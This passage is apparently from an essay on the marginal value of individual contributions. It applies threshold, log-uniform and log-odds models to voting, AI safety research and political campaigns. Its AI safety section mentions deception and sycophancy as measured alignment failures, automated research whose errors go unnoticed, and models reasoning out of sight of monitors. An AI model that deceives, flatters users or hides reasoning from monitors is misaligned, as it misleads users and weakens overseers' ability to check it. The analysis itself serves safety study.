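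Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks some tiny chance of an enormous benefit above the certainty of a modest one. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* explains why fanaticism is hard to avoid. Trading a certain benefit for a 99% chance of a vastly larger one seems good. So does each similar trade after that, which multiplies the chance by 0.99 and greatly increases the prize. After 2,000 trades, the chance is about 1 in 540 million. If every trade was an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain benefit.

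Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept such gambles reckless. Timid theories at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a larger prize, no matter how much larger it is. Theories with a probability cutoff are timid, and so are theories that cap how much value an outcome can have. The only other option is to give up transitivity, which would also undermine Hedden's argument that some torturer's switch must make a difference.

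In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) try to justify refusing to pay the mugger without giving up ordinary expected value. Their "many muggers" reply is that the mugger's promise is only one of many far-fetched possibilities, and that some of the others would reward people who keep their money.

People can decide whether to vote without solving this puzzle. A voter's 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result is based on polls and past elections, and the benefits of better government are large but limited. The mugger's victim has no evidence for her probability of one in a quadrillion, and chose it only because she was reluctant to say zero. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* tries to justify ignoring small probabilities based on the quality of the evidence behind them. That would let people refuse the mugger without also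 dismissing a voter's small chance of deciding an election.

Considering the group's choice instead of one person's doesn't help the mugger's case either. Kosonen notes that the stranger either has magical powers or doesn't, so the chance that anyone gets the happy days stays the same however many people pay him. In the asteroid case, by contrast, each extra attempt makes success more likely.

It is hard to dismiss small chances in general. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) looked for views that undermine the case for projects aimed at the distant future, and found that most of them also undermine the case for wearing seatbelts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors.

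### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

People can be cautious without ignoring any probability. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule called risk-weighted expected utility, which allows someone to care more about what happens if things go badly than about what happens if they go well. List the possible outcomes from worst to best as *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *u* be the value of each. The rule starts with the worst outcome, then adds each improvement on it, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well:

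REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(P(*x*₂ or better)) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(P(*x*ₙ)) × [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious person is Rhoda, for whom *r*(*p*) = *p*². A bet that pays 100 units on heads and nothing on tails is worth 0.5² × 100, or 25 units, to Rhoda, so she would rather have 26 for certain. If a gamble gives her a 30% chance of 3 units, a 30% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 6, then:

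REU = 3 + 0.7² × (5 − 3) + 0.4² × (6 − 5) = 4.14

The gamble's ordinary expected value is 4.8.

Rhoda doesn't have to treat her contribution as a separate gamble that she wins only if she is pivotal. If she does, she seems to have little reason to contribute to anything large, because a 0.001 chance of a benefit gets a weight of 0.001², or 0.000001, which is a thousandth of its weight in the expected-value calculation.

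### Caution about the outcome or about one's own difference

Suppose that a clean-water campaign will succeed with a probability of 0.500 without Rhoda's help and 0.501 with it. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. If she is cautious about the outcome, she values the whole situation with her help, then without it, and subtracts:

0.501² − 0.500² = 0.251001 − 0.250000 = 0.001001

This is slightly more than the 0.001 that expected value gives. If she is cautious about her own difference, she looks only at her 0.001 chance of changing the result:

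0.001² = 0.000001

Her contribution is about a thousand times less valuable on the second calculation, although it does the same thing for the campaign. People who maximize expected value never have to choose between the two methods, because the expected value of the difference always equals the difference between the expected values.

How much caution about the outcome matters depends on how likely success already is:

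| Chance of success without and with her | Expected value | Cautious about the outcome | Cautious about her own difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 and 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.000101 | 0.000001 |
| 0.500 and 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.001001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.900 and 0.901 | 0.001 | 0.001801 | 0.000001 |

Someone cautious about outcomes has good reason to give less weight to a long shot, because the campaign in the first row will probably fail with or without her. But she should give more weight than usual to making a likely success more certain. If the good outcome in the last row is that a town escapes a flood, Rhoda values a small cut in the flood risk at almost twice its expected value.

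For example, if the better candidate is worth $150 billion, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive was worth $1,250 in the earlier calculation. Rhoda would agree if she were cautious about who wins an evenly matched election, but she would value the same vote at about a thousandth of a cent if she were cautious about the difference she herself makes.

A rule for ignoring small probabilities can apply either to improbable outcomes or to a small chance of making a difference. In an even race, each candidate has about a 50% chance of winning, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes would exclude neither result, and voting would still make the better one slightly more likely. Only a rule that ignores a small chance of making a difference could justify not voting.

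### Rio and Renzo

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that being cautious about one's own difference conflicts with wanting the world to go well. In one of their examples, someone can do nothing or choose A or B before a coin toss. The extra unit for B on tails stands for any small bonus:

| | Total good if heads | Total good if tails | Difference she makes |
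|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

If she is cautious about the difference she herself makes, she may well choose A, because it is certain to do some good. With Rhoda's weighting, A scores 10 and B scores 5.25. But A gives the world an equal chance of 10 or 20, while B gives it an equal chance of 10 or 21, so nobody who cared only about how things turn out would choose A.

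One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Rejecting dominated options is a much weaker principle than maximizing expected value. But *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) shows that when people are already uncertain enough about how good the world will be, many gambles with a higher expected value also stochastically dominate the safer alternatives. The principle then supports taking worthwhile ordinary risks without requiring people to accept the most extreme ones.

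In one example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, say as bad as losing half a life. A risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. The two risky projects are linked, so if both men choose them, exactly one will succeed.

With Rhoda's weighting, Rio values his risky project at 0.5² × 4, or one life, and his safe project at 1.5. Renzo calculates the same way, so both play safe and together save the equivalent of three lives. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four for certain. The two men want the same thing, have the same information and know what the other will do. Greaves and colleagues therefore blame the result on the men's preferences, which give too much importance to each man's own success.

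The same thing can happen when people avoid a cause because nobody knows the odds. Bussaba and Rochana each choose one of two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw a single ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the first urn and, say, 11 with the second. If they both dislike unknown odds, they will both choose the first urn and save exactly ten people. If they had both chosen the second, they would have saved 11, whatever the mixture.

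*Better difference-making views*, an online article, suggests ways to fix problems with being cautious about the difference one makes. One is to rank each option's results from worst to best before comparing them with doing nothing, instead of comparing heads with heads and tails with tails. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 21, so B now comes out ahead. But if Rio and Renzo used this method with Rhoda's weighting, they would still play it safe and save fewer lives.

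### When the objection still holds

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who play safe want their own lives to be meaningful. Someone who pays for bed nets can feel that she has saved children, while someone who spends years on a cause that would have turned out the same without her may feel that she gave up a great deal for nothing. That feeling is understandable, and they don't claim that every preference must serve the general good. But if someone hopes to find meaning by helping others, it is odd for her to choose the option she expects to help them less.

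Someone can reasonably want to see results from her own work, but that doesn't make a contribution with a small chance of success less useful to other people. A lack of evidence is a better reason for doubt. If a campaigner says that a donation has a one in a billion chance of saving a billion people, the donor should ask where the figure came from. If nobody can give a reason to prefer one in a billion to one in a trillion, the expected benefit could be one life or a thousandth of a life. Nefsky reports that Cullity has a similar worry about the expected harm of a drive.

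Nefsky's own objection also holds whenever the chance multiplied by the stakes is less than the cost. A vote in the District of Columbia had an expected value of about 15 cents, even on the more generous estimate of its chance of being decisive. The expected-value calculation is enough to show that this doesn't justify $20 of time and trouble, without any cutoff for small probabilities.

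## Does AI safety research have a threshold, and what does one researcher add?

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their work is on alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. A voter can look up polls and past margins, but there is no record of how much work it takes to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, because nobody has yet worked out how to do it.

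In the simplest model, AI safety research is a race to a threshold. Making a dangerous system safe takes a certain amount of research, and the outcome is good if researchers finish it before someone builds the system. If they don't, the outcome is equally bad however close they came. An extra year of work therefore changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by a year or less.

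### A requirement of unknown size

Nobody knows how many people AI safety research needs. The discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an online survey of the field, mentions two historical extremes. The Apollo program took about 400,000 people, and Isaac Newton worked out the law of universal gravitation alone.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for problems like this. He assumes a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*. People solve it completely once they have put in *D* units of resources and get no benefit before then. The model is for one-off problems whose difficulty we can't guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. As a rough test of whether a problem fits, no range from *X* to 10*X* should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

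Cotton-Barratt suggests treating *D* as log-uniform between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, so that it is as likely to be between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 2,000 and 4,000. If *x* is the total effort and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

chance of success = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

chance added by one more unit = 1 / (*x* × ln(*b*/*a*))

Suppose, using invented figures, that success requires between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years and the field will put in 10,000. The chance of success is ln(10) / ln(1,000), or one third. One more researcher-year raises that chance by 1 / (10,000 × 6.91), or about 1 in 69,000.

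Each doubling of effort within the range adds ten percentage points, so each extra year adds less than the one before. On average, each of the 10,000 years adds a third divided by 10,000, or 1 in 30,000, which is more than twice what the next year adds. Dividing the field's chance of success by its size therefore overstates what a newcomer can expect to contribute.

The answer depends little on the upper limit. Even if the requirement could be as high as 100 million researcher-years, the extra year adds about a 1 in 115,000 chance of meeting it. The answer depends much more on *x*, because doubling the field's total effort halves what one more year adds.

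### Which total counts?

The relevant total is the field's cumulative effort by the time dangerous systems arrive, and both the size of the field and the date are uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The technical group had been growing by 21% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, its total effort by 2025 would be about 3,500 researcher-years.

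The table extends that growth and keeps the invented range of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

| Dangerous systems arrive in | Total effort by then | Chance of success | One more researcher-year adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5,100 | 23% | 1 in 35,000 |
| 2031 | 10,900 | 35% | 1 in 75,000 |
| 2035 | 23,300 | 46% | 1 in 161,000 |

An early deadline makes success less likely but an extra year of work more valuable, because fewer other people will have contributed. Cotton-Barratt (2015) similarly concludes in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should work early and favor risks that might arrive early, since more people will probably work on the later ones.

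These figures don't account for the fact that the first 3,500 researcher-years didn't solve the problem. That rules out the easiest part of the range and makes every remaining possibility about 22% more likely, so the 1 in 35,000 in the first row becomes 1 in 29,000.

The head count is also uncertain. One reader of the survey noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The survey's 600 technical researchers are spread over 67 organisations, so the two counts probably use different definitions.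 If the true total is twice the table's, the figures in the last column should be half as large.

### Five hours too late

For most research problems, extra work changes when people find a solution, not whether they do. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of finding one sooner. If *R* people are working on a problem when they solve it, one extra person-year brings the solution forward by 1/*R* of a year. For fusion, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on research, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is today. An extra dollar of research spending is then worth about $22.

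In the race picture of AI safety, gaining a few hours helps only if they turn a late solution into one that is in time, whereas getting fusion power a few hours early provides a few more hours of cheap energy. Suppose 1,700 researchers are at work when dangerous systems arrive. One extra researcher-year then brings the solution forward by about five hours. It prevents a catastrophe only if the solution would otherwise have been less than five hours late, which is the same small chance as before, expressed in time.

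A deadline also makes the lower limit *a* more important. Cotton-Barratt warns that the model fails when part of a task is known to be long. If making AI safe requires at least 50,000 researcher-years of work and the field will do only 10,000 before the deadline, an extra researcher-year does not raise the chance of success. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. If Lifland is right, the chance of success in the first row of the table should be much lower.

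This is the problem of the distant threshold again, but the evidence about where the threshold is is much weaker here than the T-shirt seller's sales records. Someone who gives equal weight to the original range and to the view that 10,000 years can't be enough should halve the 1 in 69,000 rather than round it down to zero.

### Log-odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was much gloomier in 2022. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to him, he thought that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should try to maximize the log-odds of its survival.

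The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Suppose a contribution adds a small fixed amount δ to the log-odds, whatever they are to begin with. The probability then rises by:

*p* × (1 − *p*) × δ

A push of 0.001 has these effects:

| Chance of survival before the push | Chance added |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 11,000 |
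| 1% | 1 in 101,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million |

The same push does 25 times as much good when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 1%, much as a vote matters more in a close race. It also does little at 99%, where the problem is nearly solved. Cotton-Barratt's model implies nearly the opposite advice for someone who thinks success is unlikely. With the invented range, the chance of success is 1% when the field has put in only 1,072 researcher-years, and one more researcher-year then adds about 1 in 7,400 to that chance, far more than it would later.

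The right advice for newcomers depends on why success is unlikely. They can add a lot if hardly anyone has tried yet, but probably can't if many people have tried and the problem still looks hopeless.

Log-odds are a convenient measure of progress but can mislead someone combining different views of how hard the problem is. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%, but the second change adds 17 percentage points to the chance of saving the world and the first adds only one. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 50% should expect 96% of the value of a small gain in log-odds to come from the 50% case.

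The reply to Yudkowsky recommends something similar in its title, which is to play to your outs. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand, and a player who is behind should play as if it were coming. The reply accepts the aim of maximizing log-odds for the sake of argument, but argues that Yudkowsky's talk of "dying with dignity" is demotivating. Playing to one's outs is sound as long as the outs are real. A researcher who plans only for a world where someone else makes a convenient breakthrough still has to multiply the value of her work by the chance that the breakthrough happens.

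### Ten failures with no threshold

Much of the harm AI does comes in degrees, although the discussion above treats safety as a single problem that people either solve or don't. For example, a chatbot that lies to users half as often does roughly half as much harm by lying.

Recent experiments on such problems also bear on what one researcher adds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and following disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small language model. They read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and shared the score with one another. The score was how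 much of the gap between the original model's behavior and perfect behavior the method closed, so raising truthful answers from 60% to 80% would score a half.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

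A second comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to join the field. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so the researchers detected no benefit from an experienced researcher's idea for these failures.

If AI agents supply most of the field's effort, the total *x* could grow enormously. At 200,000 researcher-years, one more human year would add only about 1 in 1.4 million. But that assumes an agent's year and a person's year are interchangeable, which Chen and colleagues claim only for failures that researchers can already measure. When a failure is new or rare, agents have no score to improve. If a person builds a good test for it, agents can start working on it, and her contribution includes some of what they achieve.

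*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a more worrying limit. Much alignment research involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor anybody else notices. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned their next system. Cotton-Barratt's update after years without success also depends on people being able to recognise a solution. If they might not, a researcher who finds a serious mistake in an accepted solution can restart work that everyone else had stopped, which could be worth far more than one researcher-year.

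### One big problem or many small ones?

AI safety may also consist of many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, predicts that in fields with many one-off problems, results grow with the logarithm of the resources used. He finds support in data on drug approvals and the history of research. Returns are logarithmic in these fields because people solve the easy problems first, whereas in the single-problem model they are logarithmic because nobody knows where the threshold is. In a field with many problems, people can also see progress as solutions accumulate.

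One researcher's expected difference depends on whether each solution is useful by itself. In an example with three independent problems, each has the invented range of difficulty and receives 10,000 researcher-years. If each solution prevents a third of the harm, an extra year on one problem prevents an expected 1/207,000 or so of the total harm. If the world is safe only when people solve all three, the extra year helps only if the other two get solved, which has a 1 in 9 chance, so it raises the chance of safety by about 1 in 620,000.

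Two teams working on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have shifted toward nearer-term goals. Anthropic's team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. This proved difficult, and the team now favors work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems.

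The change makes sense for anyone who thinks dangerous systems may arrive within a few years and that a half-finished explanation is of little use. It would be a mistake for the whole field to make it if dangerous systems are 15 years away and making them safe requires the complete explanation.

### The best effort and the weakest

Adding up researcher-years also assumes that the outcome depends on the total amount of work. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two kinds of public good that don't depend on the total. When each landowner on a low-lying island builds a section of the sea wall, the lowest section determines whether the island floods. When several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, only one needs to hit it.

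Solving a safety problem is more like shooting down the missile. Once one team publishes a good method, others can copy it, and the second-best method is of little use. If 600 equally able researchers work independently on the same problem, one more has a 1 in 601 chance of finding the best solution. Even if she does, she adds only the difference in value between her solution and the next best. This gives researchers a reason to try different approaches.

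Using the solution is more like building the sea wall, because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose four companies each have an independent 90% chance of avoiding one. The chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one of them has only a 50% chance, the overall chance falls to about 36%. Where a researcher works then matters, because raising the weak company's chance by one percentage point adds 0.73 points to the overall chance, compared with 0.41 at a strong company.

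According to Mentat, Olson counted about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. One more person would therefore increase xAI's safety staff by at least a third and OpenAI's by about half a percent. But a company may have few safety staff because its managers don't want their advice, in which case the newcomer might change very little.

### What does a six-week delay buy?

Researchers can also finish in time if dangerous capabilities arrive later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. When Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, the AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Lifland reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of only two to three days, although the group thinks the model slightly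 underestimates the effect.

So only about 6% of the six weeks remains. Lifland points out that the company's other research would continue during the delay, which reduces its effect.

Each day of waiting postpones superintelligence by more when the wait applies to every new model. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures Project model and estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because developers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

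Postponement gives every safety researcher extra time, so it can be converted into researcher-years. With 600 technical researchers:

| Change | Modeled postponement | Extra safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay at one company | 2 to 3 days | about 4 researcher-years |
| 14-day wait before using each new model | 37 days | about 60 researcher-years |
| 60-day wait before using each new model | 126 days | about 210 researcher-years |

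Delaying a leading company's main product added four researcher-years, so if one employee had a 10% chance of being pivotal in that decision, her expected contribution was 0.4 researcher-years, on top of her ordinary work. Four researcher-years may still seem a small gain for such a delay. The table excludes any effect on other companies, and getting all of them to wait would probably take legislation or an international agreement.

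### Replaceable hires and faster capabilities

So far, an extra researcher-year has meant a year of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, but someone who takes a job in the field often displaces another applicant. If there is an 80% chance that an equally good person would have filled the post, the (1 − *s*) factor from the discussion of pre-emption reduces 1 in 69,000 to 1 in 345,000, plus the effect of whatever the displaced applicant does instead. The reduction is much smaller for someone who fills a post that has been empty for a year.

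Safety research may also bring dangerous systems closer. The example critics cite most is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it turned erratic text generators into chatbots that companies could sell, which drew money into the industry. Defenders reply that companies had strong reasons to find such a method anyway. They add that safety researchers learn most from capable models, and that a method for making systems do what people want is bound to have commercial uses.

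Converting the side effect into researcher-years shows how large it must be to cancel the benefit. If 600 people work on technical safety, the field loses one researcher-year if dangerous systems arrive 1/600 of a year, or about 15 hours, sooner. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and progress depends only on their combined effort, one extra worker brings dangerous systems forward by 1/10,000 of a year, or a little under an hour.

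A safety researcher whose work also helped capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities worker does would therefore lose only about 6% of her contribution. She would have to speed up capabilities 17 times as much as that worker to do more harm than good. The defenders are probably right about most safety research, because so many more people work on capabilities than on safety. The critics have a point about rare, influential ideas. If human feedback brought dangerous systems forward by even a month, a field of 600 people lost 50 researcher-years, which the technique's safety benefits would have to outweigh.

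### Published estimates

A few people have published estimates of what one person adds. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures contributions in microdooms, each of which is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. It assumes that 350 people work in the field, that 100,000 would be ideal, that reaching the ideal would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that returns are logarithmic. One more career then averts:

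0.2 / (350 × ln(100,000)) ≈ 0.00005, or about 49 microdooms

The essay calls its own models "extremely naive and simple". Its formula is Cotton-Barratt's with a lower limit of one person, which has the odd implication that the first 350 people had already cut existential risk by ten percentage points. If the benefits began only with the 100th person, the first 350 would have cut the risk by under four points, and the value of the next career would rise to 83 microdooms. Updating the size of the field to 1,100 people in the original formula lowers that value to 16 microdooms.

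*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates the value of one additional early-career researcher from assumptions about AI risk, how much research can reduce it, how replaceable the researcher is and how many people are at stake. With inputs meant to be very conservative, the estimate is a few million dollars a year in "GiveWell-equivalent" terms. This means that her work each year does as much good as donating that amount to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save lives. The essay presents this figure as what follows from sceptical assumptions about AI, not as a best guess.

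By the estimates Kosonen cites, a $10,000 donation to AI safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion.

To compare the three, suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a career in the field lasts ten years, the best charities save a life for $5,000, "a few million" means $3 million, and a researcher costs $150,000 a year.

| Estimate | Microdooms averted per year | Expected lives saved per year |
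|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | 4.9 | 39,000 |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* | 0.075 | 600 |
| The donation figures Kosonen cites | 0.0015 | 12 |

The highest estimate is over 3,000 times the lowest, and there is little evidence for choosing between them. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to judge whether such grants are worth their cost. It rules out randomized trials as impossible and recommends estimating intermediate results and doing rough sanity checks instead. In a discussion titled *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel says that AI changes so quickly that each estimate is soon out of date.

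For some decisions, though, even the lowest estimate is high enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses a standard figure for what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death, which makes avoiding a 1% risk worth $100,000 per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even if future generations count for nothing. At $100,000 per person for each 1% of risk, lowering the risk to 330 million Americans by 0.0015 microdooms is worth about $5 million, or 33 times the cost of the researcher.

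A donor choosing between causes has to apply a harder test and ask whether AI safety research saves a life for less money than the best charities do. On the most pessimistic estimate, it saves a life for about $12,500, two and a half times what the best charities need. On the middle estimate, the figure is $250. If the donor counts only people alive today, the choice between research and bed nets depends on which estimate she believes. She would be wise to check how many existing researchers each estimate is based on.

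## What can one person add to political support for AI safety measures?

Most people will never do AI safety research, but they can phone a legislator, sign a petition or join a march. Lifland thinks that making the risks of AI very small would probably take international coordination, and governments are more likely to attempt that if enough people demand it. How many people are enough depends on two kinds of threshold.

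Formal thresholds are set by law, so anyone can look them up. If all 100 US senators vote, it takes 51 of them to remove a clause from a bill and 67 to override a president's veto. A ballot measure needs a set number of valid signatures. One senator is far more likely to cast the deciding vote than one voter among 130 million.

A person's behavioural threshold is the number of other people who must act before that person will. One supporter might join a march if 10,000 others are going, while her neighbour would want 100,000. Nobody can look these numbers up. Citizens can't vote in the Senate, so they usually affect a formal threshold through behavioural ones. For example, enough callers might persuade a senator whose vote then decides a bill.

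### A riot that depends on one person

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before she does it too. At that point, the benefits to her of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, so his threshold is 0. Another will riot once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on up to someone who will join only if the other 99 are already rioting. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, and before long all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window but nobody would join him, even though the crowd would be almost identical.

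In the original crowd, no one riots unless everyone with a lower threshold does. If the person with a threshold of 40 stays at home, only the 40 people with lower thresholds riot, so her absence reduces the riot by 60 people, including herself. The average reduction across the whole crowd is 50.5 people.

One person has almost none of this influence when slightly more people take part than each threshold requires. Suppose there are 200 people, two with each threshold from 0 to 99. If any one of them stays home, the other 199 still riot. An early supporter can therefore bring in many others, but only if the next people to join need exactly one more participant.

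The example also shows that a group's enthusiasm is a poor guide to what it will do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that the crowd in which everyone riots has a fairly high average threshold of 49.5, while a crowd with a much lower average may do nothing because nobody will throw the first rock. They also found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes a group more predictable. This is plausible because someone with a threshold of 2 who occasionally joins a single rioter can keep the riot growing when nobody has a threshold of 1. Randomness also makes the outcome less likely to depend on one particular person.

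### The 25% experiment

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small committed minority can change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices, and didn't know the group's size.

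Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the final round an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name every time. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%.

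A minority can win with less than half the group because its members never give way. Centola and colleagues' model assumes that everyone else picks the name that would have worked best in their last dozen or so meetings. Someone who happens to meet several members of the minority in a row may switch, and then others have to match that person too. In large populations, the model's tipping point is a minority of 24.3%, or less if people have shorter memories.

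If the minority's size made no difference, the chance that the five groups that switched would be exactly the five with the larger minorities would be 1 in 252. The experiment is therefore good evidence that size matters, but weaker evidence that one person can tip a group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had one more member than the one that failed, but the two groups also contained different people, and the researchers ran each only once.

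Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere. Earlier simulations had suggested 10%, and observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or 40%. People may be attached to an existing norm, whereas the players had little reason to prefer one name to another once their partners had switched. A senator who opposes an AI law because it would hurt employers in their state gains nothing by joining its supporters. The experiment is more relevant to whether politicians treat AI catastrophe as a respectable topic, since each of them would rather not be the only one talking about it.

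### Does 3.5% of the population always win?

Political campaigners often quote a much lower figure, 3.5% of the population. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence and found that none had failed after that share of the population took part in a single peak event. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

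*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the figure as a tendency among past movements rather than a law. An uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed although over 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5% participation. Momentum, organisation and leadership are probably as important as numbers. They often come before large turnout, so a large crowd may be partly a sign that a movement was already winning.

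The rule may not apply to AI legislation. According to Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, the original data covered 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with aims such as regime change or secession, and Chenoweth has warned that the findings might not apply to campaigns for reform. The campaigns in the data also grew before anyone had heard of the rule, and a movement that concentrates on reaching 3.5% may skip the organising that made earlier crowds effective.

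Protests can also have effects that don't depend on reaching the 3.5% threshold. In Krugman (2025), *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, Chenoweth says that even one day of widespread protest can shift public opinion, policy and election turnout, though sometimes only modestly. If raising turnout from one million to two million increased a campaign's chance of success from 20% to 30%, each extra marcher would add an average of 1 in 10 million to that chance.

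### Marching only if 100,000 others will

A march may never start if everyone is waiting for a large crowd, even when many people want it to happen. A conditional pledge can solve this problem. People promise to take part if enough others make the same promise, which shows they are willing before anyone has to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, a page called *March to Stop Superintelligence* lets people pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning such systems. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they think a small march can send the wrong message. By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 had asked for updates.

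The condition greatly reduces a signer's risk. Suppose the trip would cost her $500 in money and time. If she promises to go regardless, she may spend that on a march that hardly anyone attends. If she signs the conditional pledge and it has a 5% chance of reaching 100,000, her expected cost is $25, and she makes the trip only if the march is large. Refunds have a similar effect in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game.

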